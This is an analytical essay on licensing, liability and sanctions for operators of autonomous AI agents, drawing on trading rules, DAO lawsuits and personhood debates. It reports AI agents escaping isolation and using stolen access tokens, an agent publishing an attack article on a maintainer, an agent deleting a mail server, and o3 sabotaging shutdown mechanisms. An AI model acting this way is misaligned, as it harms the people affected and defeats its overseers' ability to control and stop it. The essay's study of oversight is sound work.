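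Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to intervene again, and the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Perplexity can therefore keep shopping on Amazon for its users, but these decisions concerned only the temporary order and did not end the lawsuit. After the August ruling, Amazon said it remained "confident in our case", according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

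### Why a licence needs a gatekeeper

A licensing requirement is only as strong as someone's ability to refuse unlicensed operators. A share order has to pass through a broker, which can reject it, and the SEC calls brokers "gatekeepers" to the markets for this reason. Wikipedia can block accounts, and Blizzard can close them. Knight's accident happened largely because the broker had no automatic way to stop erroneous orders at the last step. It had checks at earlier stages, but nothing compared the orders leaving its last system with those that had entered it.

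Gatekeepers also have to know who they are dealing with. An exchange knows which broker sent each order, but Amazon receives a request from a customer's browser and may not be able to tell whether a person or an agent sent it. If a law allowed only licensed operators to do certain things and let websites ask for proof of a licence, operators would have a reason to sign their requests.

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning complicates any such law. If the customer is the one who accesses the shop, a careless definition of "operator" could require millions of shoppers to get a licence. A better law would place the duty on the company that supplies and controls the service, whether its software runs on its own servers or on the customer's laptop.

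### What a state licence could require

The trading rules offer a starting point for licence conditions:

| Condition | For trading firms in the EU | For operators of powerful agents |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Enough staff who understand the programs, with continuing training | Named staff who can interpret the agents' logs and have authority to stop them |
| Testing | A separate test environment and a designated person who approves each release | Isolation that independent experts have tried to break, and approval before agents get internet access |
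| Limits | Maximum order values and automatic suspension after repeated executions | Caps on spending, requests and the number of agents, with automatic suspension |
| Monitoring | Real-time checks by the trader and an independent risk team | Immediate alerts when agents contact unexpected systems, with review by someone outside the project |
| Shutdown | The ability to cancel all outstanding orders at once | The ability to stop all agents and cancel their credentials at once, with regular drills |
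| Money | Minimum capital | Insurance or assets that match the harm the agents could do |

Conditions like these would have mattered most in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Under a licence, someone independent of the project could have decided in late June whether the tests should continue, and any agent gaining unauthorised internet access could have triggered an automatic suspension. An inspector would also have had reason to ask why nobody had acted on the sightings in May.

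A licence would also give operators who cannot pay damages something to lose, because revoking it could end their business. The threat would be weaker against someone who could start again under another name, so the authority would have to check who is behind each application.

The UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 is a harder case, because a government might be tempted to exempt its own testers. It would be better for a separate authority to license them on the same terms as companies, because their agents can do as much harm to strangers.

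### Where to draw the line

Many AI laws apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, because computing power is fairly easy to measure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. These thresholds are designed for developers and are a poor guide to what an operator does with a model. A huge model that summarises news articles is much less dangerous than a small open-weight one that has hacking tools and a list of targets.

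A licensing threshold for operators should depend on what their agents could do to other people's systems. An operator might need a licence to run agents with hacking tools, models whose usual safeguards it has removed, or very large numbers of agents that can spend money or change data on other people's systems. Someone who uses one agent to buy shoes would not need one.

Agents should not be exempt merely because their operator intends to keep them offline. OpenAI had tried to isolate its hacking tests from the internet, so a rule limited to agents with authorised internet access would not have covered them. Libera.Chat's assumption is safer here too. The authority should consider what the agents could do if they got online.

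Operators may also try to evade any numerical limit. If a licence were required to run 1,000 or more agents, a company could avoid needing one by setting up two subsidiaries with 600 agents each. Regulators usually deal with this by counting related companies together.

### Has any government tried it?

Licensing the operators of general-purpose online agents appears to be largely untested. The closest precedent is California's permit system for driverless cars. To test or deploy the cars, companies need a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles and $5 million of insurance or an equivalent financial guarantee. In October 2023 the department suspended Cruise's permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. It also concluded that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department could act within weeks, without waiting for a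 court to decide who was liable. But driverless cars are easier to police than online agents, because anyone can see an unlicensed car on the street.

Since August 2023, China has required security assessments and official filings for generative AI services that could influence public opinion. This works much like a licence for the company offering the service, but it mainly covers the content AI gives the public rather than what agents do to other people's computers.

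Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would bring the United States close to licensing, but providers could begin by attesting to their own compliance, whereas a licensing authority would examine them first.

### Cost and capture

Compliance staff, independent tests and insurance cost a large company little relative to its revenue, but they could keep a start-up out of business. Proportionate rules can reduce this burden. The EU's trading standard takes account of the nature, scale and complexity of each firm's business, and Wikipedia allows a few test edits in its sandbox without approval. A high threshold for needing a licence would help small operators more than lighter paperwork, because most of them would not have to apply.

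Large companies may also shape a licensing system to suit themselves. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that the government should license the most capable AI models, and critics suspected him of wanting to burden smaller competitors. That objection is weaker for a licence aimed at the conduct seen in 2026, which would at first apply to companies like OpenAI, but those companies would still have the most experts available to advise on the rules. Lawmakers could limit their influence by requiring measurable results, such as stopping every agent within a minute, instead of prescribing the tools that the largest laboratories already use.

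Even an honest authority may license mainly people who resemble its own members. Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group consists of experienced bot writers, who know what goes wrong with bots but may be sympathetic to other bot writers. Wikipedia offsets this by discussing approvals in public, where editors who dislike a bot can object.

### Operators abroad

An operator who cannot get a licence in one country can run agents from another. Stock markets handle this fairly well, because a foreign trader still needs a broker to reach the exchange. Under MiFID II, a firm that gives clients direct access to a market must make sure those clients follow the rules.

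Cloud, payment and AI companies could act as gatekeepers for agents, as in the proposals for registries. Their checks would reach many foreign operators who depend on American or European suppliers, but not someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines.

Mavračić argues in *Governing AI that actually listens* that approval procedures become meaningless when thousands of self-hosted agents run at once and start further agents. He would instead build the rules into each agent, so that software checks every decision as the agent makes it. Such checks would be useful, and a licence could require them, but they are a poor substitute for outside control if the operator can edit them, as the operator of TomWikiAssist apparently did. An agent can also recognise a limit and still ignore it, as OpenAI's agents did.

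### Platforms as judges

When a platform decides which agents to admit, it may be protecting its users or its profits. Amazon has its own shopping assistant and earns money from advertisements that an agent might ignore. It also has a legitimate interest in knowing when software is using a customer's account. Judge Milan Smith wrote in the Ninth Circuit's opinion, quoted by MediaPost, that banning Perplexity's agent "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

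Civil-liberties groups took a similar view of the law. *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, explains that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union filed a brief opposing Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws. If breaking a website's rules were a computer crime, the website's owner would in effect be writing criminal law.

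Platforms do not need that power to exclude agents. Libera.Chat can disconnect a bot, and few people would want a court to make a volunteer network accept one. The case for outside review is stronger for larger platforms, because people lose far more when they cannot use an agent on Amazon than when they cannot use one in a chat room. Warner's bill reflects this by requiring only the largest platforms to admit agents.

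A state licence could narrow these disputes. If an authority had checked an operator's monitoring and shutdown procedures, a dominant shop would need specific evidence to reject that operator's agents as unsafe. Wikipedia should still be free to refuse a licensed agent, because its editors also have to judge whether they want the agent's work.

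## Who answers when the operator cannot be found or cannot pay?

An authority can withdraw a licence only if it has identified the operator, and a victim can collect damages only if the operator has money. The operator may be unidentified or unable to pay when someone runs an agent anonymously on their own machine, when agents from several companies cause harm together, or when an agent controls its own funds.

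### An agent with no company in the middle

After a matplotlib maintainer rejected its code early in 2026, the agent behind the crabby-rathbun account published an article attacking him. His Shamblog post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes the aftermath. The agent's operator eventually came forward, but anonymously. The operator had run the agent with OpenClaw, the open-source agent software, on a virtual machine with its own accounts, and had switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent did.

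The operator supervised the agent very little. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack, the operator told it to be more professional and left it running for six days. The maintainer thinks it 75% likely that the agent published the article without its operator's approval, 20% likely that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% likely that a person wrote it while posing as an agent. He cannot be sure because he has no logs beyond the agent's activity on GitHub.

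These odds matter less for liability than the operator's anonymity. An operator who told the agent to write the article would be responsible for it, and one who let an agent publish posts about real people without reading them first was arguably careless. But the maintainer would have to identify the operator before he could collect any damages.

OpenClaw's users can rent a model from a company or run one on their own machines, as *Agents Unleashed* explains. A company that rents out the model can at least cancel the account. If the operator runs an open-weight model at home, nobody else holds the agent's logs or can switch it off. Mavračić observes that central visibility disappears once someone deploys such an agent. A victim then has to look for other companies that the agent depends on:

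| Company | What it may know | What it can do | When it cannot help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Payment details and the agent's requests | Cancel access to the model | The model runs on the operator's own machine |
| Cloud host | Payment details and network addresses | Switch off the machine and preserve its files | The agent runs at home |
| Payment company | The customer's verified identity | Freeze funds | The agent spends nothing, or pays from a private cryptocurrency account |
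| Platform | An email address, login addresses and posts | Suspend the account and preserve the record | The operator opens a new account |
| Internet provider | The subscriber's name and address | Name the subscriber under a court order | The operator hides behind a proxy |

In the United States, a victim can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to order these companies to disclose what they know. Many courts first require some evidence that the claim is sound, because companies and politicians have used such lawsuits to unmask their critics. The platform may have only an email address, so the victim may need a second order for the email company and a third for the internet provider. This process can easily cost more than the victim lost. If the search leads abroad, the victim also needs a foreign court to cooperate.

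Making intermediaries pay would spare the injured person the search for the operator. *Who is responsible for agentic AI?* (Rens and Haller, 2025) recommends holding service providers liable because they are often best placed to provide compensation. This makes sense for a company that sells a finished agent, but less for one that rents out blank virtual machines, since liability would probably lead it to turn away too many harmless customers.

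A better rule would make hosts liable only if they ignored a credible complaint. The EU's Digital Services Act already treats illegal content this way. A host is generally not liable until it knows about the content, and must then act quickly. A similar rule for agents could have covered the six days that crabby-rathbun kept running. It would not compensate victims for harm done before the complaint, and people could abuse it by filing false complaints against a competitor's agent.

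American law gives platforms more protection. Section 230, a federal statute, largely shields them from liability for what their users publish. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that the reason for this shield, protecting human speech, is considerably weaker when the speaker is an autonomous agent. That may be right, but a platform often cannot tell whether an agent or its operator wrote a post, and the maintainer himself was not certain.

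Someone who runs an open-weight model at home, behind a proxy and in a country that does not enforce foreign judgments, can probably avoid all these measures. Platforms can still block the agent's accounts, which limits further damage. A victim would get money only from her own insurance or a compensation fund.

### When several companies' agents cause the harm

Responsibility can be hard to assign even when only one agent acts. *Agents of Chaos* describes an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request. When agents from several companies are involved, it is possible that nobody made a recognisable mistake.

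Suppose company X's shopping assistant asks company Y's agent for the price of some shoes, and Y's agent uses company Z's agent to read a small shop's web page. Each company has set its agent to try up to ten times if it gets no answer, which is an ordinary setting. One day the shop's server is slow. Z's agent tries ten times and reports a failure, so Y's agent asks it again, up to ten times in all. X's agent does the same with Y's agent. One price check can now produce 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 requests. With thousands of customers looking for shoes, the server crashes and the shop's database is damaged beyond use. Restoring it costs $90,000.

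Reid and colleagues warn of failures like this, which no single organisation's controls can address. X, Y and Z could not see one another's settings, so a court might well find that none of them was careless. The shop would then get nothing in a negligence case, however the court divided liability.

*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes two ways around this. A court could infer carelessness from the accident itself, or treat running such systems as a risky activity that carries strict liability. Either way, the court would still have to decide who pays. All three companies contributed equally, because if any one of them had allowed only one try, each price check would have produced at most 100 requests. An equal share is therefore $30,000.

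Under proportionate liability, each company pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the shop can collect the whole $90,000 from any of them, and whoever pays can claim the others' shares from them. A coordinator rule would make X pay everything, because its agent started and directed the work. The shop would recover these amounts:

| Rule | All three can pay | Z cannot be found | X is bankrupt |
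|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate | $90,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Joint and several | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Coordinator only | $90,000 | $90,000 | $0 |

Joint and several liability is best for the shop. According to Gabison and Xian, courts also use it when they cannot determine how much each party contributed to the harm.

The rules also affect who takes precautions. Suppose the accident has a 10% chance each year, so the expected loss is $9,000 a year. Z could prevent it by limiting its requests to any one website, at a cost of $1,000 a year. X cannot see Z's traffic and would have to spend $12,000 a year on monitoring. Under the coordinator rule, X won't spend $12,000 to avoid an expected loss of $9,000, and Z has no reason to spend anything. If Z bears a third of the loss, it can avoid an expected loss of $3,000 a year by spending $1,000, so it installs the limit.

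Gabison and Xian make the same objection in general terms, arguing that liability for the coordinating agent alone gives nobody a reason to improve the agents under it. X could offer to pay for Z's limit, but it has a contract only with Y and may not know that Z exists.

Under joint and several liability, Y could have to pay the full $90,000 if X went bankrupt and Z disappeared. Many American states have limited the rule for this reason. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), which draws on experiments with mock jurors, proposes an exception for generative AI that would make negligent deployers and users jointly liable. It notes that Nevada and Oregon generally use proportionate liability but keep joint liability for some environmental harm. It also concludes that jurors are unlikely to find an innocent company at fault just to get a victim paid. But the proposal covers only negligent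 parties, so X, Y and Z might all escape it.

California's AB 316 would stop each of the three companies from blaming its own agent, but each could still blame the other two. In June 2026, Srinivasan proposed on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog that regulators require a log entry whenever one agent hands work to another. The entry would record which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. She also suggested that legislators choose an explicit rule for dividing liability, such as presuming that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless the developer shows otherwise.

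These ideas would work well together. The shop could claim from X, the company it can most likely identify, and X could use the logs to find Y and Z and recover their shares. The logs would not show how large those shares should be, because each company's records would contain only ten ordinary attempts.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests modeling liability for groups of agents on company law, which makes a firm liable as a whole. A firm can pay damages from its own assets, but when three strangers' agents happen to work together, the group has no assets of its own unless someone sets up a shared fund before an accident.

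If an agent picks up a harmful strategy from thousands of other agents, the harm may not be traceable to any one person's decisions. Crabby-rathbun's operator said that the agent had absorbed material on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that reportedly had 1.5 million of them by February 2026. When harm spreads this way, *Operational Agency* would examine the platform, because allowing agents to interact without moderation is a choice about safety that a court can judge. Gabison and Xian expect a platform's liability to depend on how much control it exercises. That standard could discourage platforms from monitoring agents at all, so it would be safer to judge them by the control they could reasonably have exercised.

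### An agent with its own money

Whoever has the private key to a blockchain account can spend its money. Software can store and use a key as easily as a person can, and no bank has to approve the customer. An agent could therefore sell a service, collect payment in cryptocurrency and rent the computers it runs on. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) calls this "launch-and-detach", because the agent no longer needs its creator.

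People have already tried to put software beyond the reach of the law by giving up formal ownership. The company bZeroX ran a blockchain system that let customers bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. In August 2021 it transferred control to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that makes decisions through votes recorded on a blockchain. The group later took the name Ooki DAO. According to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of such trading, the founders believed the transfer would protect the system from regulation.

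The CFTC sued Ooki DAO in September 2022. The DAO had no office or registered agent, so the regulator delivered the papers through a help chat box and a discussion forum on the DAO's website, as Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence* recounts. The court accepted this method of delivery. It also accepted that the DAO was an unincorporated association, the legal category for a group of people who pursue a common purpose without forming a company. The CFTC defined the DAO's members as the people who had used their Ooki voting tokens to govern the system.

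Nobody appeared in court for the DAO. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations, and banned the DAO from further violations. The judge stressed that the token holders controlled the system because they could vote to change its code, suspend trading and direct its funds.

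The order also covered companies that hosted the website or registered its address, but it did not require anyone to shut down the trading software on the blockchain, according to Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO with Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem*. The founders had already settled for $250,000, Blockworks reported.

The case is weaker as a precedent than it looks because the DAO did not defend itself, so the judge had to assume that the CFTC's factual claims were true. The penalty was also owed to the government, not to customers. In a separate lawsuit over a theft of users' cryptocurrency, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), a federal court in San Diego allowed the victims to argue that the holders of voting tokens were partners in a business, which would make each of them personally liable for its debts.

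The same reasoning would apply to anyone who creates a supposedly independent agent but can still change its instructions, withdraw its money or switch it off. It is less useful if nobody has kept any control. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the government could not sanction certain blockchain programs as someone's property, because nobody could alter them or exclude others from using them. A victim could still argue that releasing an agent that nobody could stop was careless, but she would have to find the person who released it.

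In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) proposes finding a new owner for an untraceable agent. If the agent runs on a server that one person or company uses exclusively, he would usually treat that person or company as its owner. If it runs in a shared cloud, the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody of it would become the owner. If an agent is too troublesome for anyone to want, the government or a charity could pay a bounty for capturing it.

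A bounty could motivate skilled people to find harmful agents. But Fagan is mainly concerned with lost tax revenue and economic waste, and his ownership rules don't by themselves compensate people an agent harmed before it was captured. If a new owner inherited the agent's debts, few people would want to capture one that had done serious damage. A court could instead use the agent's money to pay its victims first and let the captor keep the rest.

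Another proposal is to require agents to deposit money before they act. *The Agent Economy* (2026) recommends starting with full liability for the person who creates or runs an agent, then gradually moving to insurance and cryptocurrency deposits. A victim can be paid from a deposit even if the operator cannot be found. But someone must still judge whether the claim is valid, and the deposit could lose its value if the currency collapses. Relieving the creator of liability would also mean that the party best able to prevent the harm no longer answers for it, so deposits should supplement the creator's liability rather than replace it.

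### Could the agent itself be the defendant?

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually giving the most advanced robots the legal status of "electronic persons". The robots would then be responsible for compensating for the damage they caused. This status would not necessarily have given them human rights, since companies are already legal persons.

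In April 2018, more than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics sent the European Commission an open letter opposing the proposal to give robots legal personality. They argued that it overestimated what robots could do and that no existing model of personhood suited robots. They said that treating a robot like a human being would imply that it had human rights, and that the company model didn't fit because a company always has people who represent and direct it. The Commission did not create the status, and in October 2020 the European Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

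An electronic person's assets matter most to a victim, because a judgment against an agent with no money is worthless. It may even leave her worse off if the agent's creator can argue that she has already sued the only responsible party. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns that new legal entities of this kind could produce "responsibility without retribution".

Later proposals therefore require the agent to have assets. *Self-Sovereign Agent* discusses a limited status under which an agent could be sued, fined and made to carry insurance or post a bond, without having human-like rights. Maritime law similarly lets a claimant sue a ship itself. A court can detain the ship in port and sell it to pay the claimant, even if the owner stays abroad. This works because a ship is valuable and can be in only one place at a time.

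The most detailed version is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, in *How to Count AIs*. People would own an A-corp and have to disclose their ownership, but AI agents would run it. It could own property, make contracts and appear in court. An agent would need the A-corp's digital certificate to act for it, and the A-corp could not escape liability by claiming that an agent had exceeded its authority. The owners would have limited liability, but could lose it if they gave the A-corp too little capital or used it for fraud.

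Suppose an A-corp with $50,000 does the $90,000 of damage to the shop's database. The shop gets $50,000 without having to prove which agent was responsible, and a court might make the owners pay the rest. The shop is better off than if it had to sue an anonymous operator, but worse off than if a solvent company had run the agents directly. Mandatory insurance, or a minimum amount of capital like the bond in Werbach's proposal, could cover the shortfall.

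*How to Count AIs* also claims that A-corps would make the agents themselves behave better. It compares agents to employees. If a Walmart employee commits murder, punishing only Walmart would make little sense, because the employee knew the plan and could easily have dropped it. Agents likewise pursue goals that their users cannot fully see, and they need money and computing power to achieve them. If harmful conduct costs an A-corp its money, the agents that run it have a reason to avoid such conduct and to keep other agents from misusing the certificate.

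This argument may hold for an agent that manages a business for years, but it is much weaker for the agents in the 2026 incidents. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face had temporary tasks and owned nothing, so they had nothing to lose from a fine, and a court would have imposed it long after their tasks ended. The theory also assumes that agents will weigh distant penalties sensibly, which nobody has yet tested with real lawsuits.

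Several American states have moved to rule out AI personhood. Idaho passed a ban in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). These laws stop government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person, as Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* explains. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and Tennessee's legislature passed one in April. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) says the governor signed the Tennessee bill, although The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in June.

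Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* is broader. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from legal personhood. It would also prevent them from acting as managers or owning property, according to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws*. A ban on AI managers would seem to rule out A-corps.

These bans stop a creator from claiming that an agent is legally responsible for itself, which keeps some pressure on people to be careful. But they don't help a victim who cannot find the person responsible, and a law that says an agent cannot own property won't stop it from using a cryptocurrency key.

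Creators may get around a narrow ban by using an ordinary company. Blycha and colleagues cite the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who argues that existing American law already lets a limited liability company's internal agreement bind it to follow an algorithm's decisions. The AI would control the company without being a legal person itself. Lawmakers worried about liability shields should therefore give at least as much attention to who owns such companies and how much capital they have as to the ban itself.

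### Punishing software that can be copied

Anyone with access to an agent can copy its model files, instructions and stored memories, but they can't copy its money, and each copy needs its own computing power to run. These limits affect what each sanction can achieve.

**Shutdown** stops the harm a running copy is doing. It works well when one company controls every copy. OpenAI could stop all use of its research model in July 2026 because it had never released the model. Shutting down one OpenClaw agent accomplishes less, since its operator can start another from the same text files within minutes. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

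The threat of shutdown may also be a poor deterrent. *How to Count AIs* describes experiments in which OpenAI's o3, an older model, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When researchers also told models they would never run again, those that already resisted shutdown did so more often. An agent that behaves this way might evade a threatened shutdown instead of following the rules.

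**Seizure** of an agent's money or computing power is harder to undo by copying, because an agent that copies itself has to divide its existing money with the copy. *How to Count AIs* therefore argues that a stolen set of model files is of little use without resources to run it. Seizure is also the only one of these sanctions that can compensate a victim. A court can order a cloud company to cut off the agent or an exchange to freeze its funds, but it may be unable to take cryptocurrency without the private key. Agents depend less on their own resources if they steal computing power or, as OpenAI's agents did, other people's access tokens.

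**Retraining** can change how a model behaves in every product its developer still controls, but not in copies that other people already have. It may teach the model to hide misconduct instead of giving it up, so a court that ordered retraining should also require independent tests afterwards. The order would punish the developer, who has to pay for the work and may lose sales, more than it would punish the model.

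Governments can also order a developer to stop using a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-app company, delete facial-recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent. A commenter on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post, would go further and ban everyone from running a harmful model until its creators proved it was safer. The ban would cover models derived from it, and large data centres might have to scan for similar files. The commenter concedes that people could get around this, since even a small change to a model alters its files and small models don't need a large data centre.

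Whoever stops a harmful agent should first save a copy of its files in a secure place. The maintainer whom crabby-rathbun attacked asked its operator to shut it down, but asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, so that a public record would survive. Investigators could use the saved files to replay the case and test whether the agent would have written the article without being told to.
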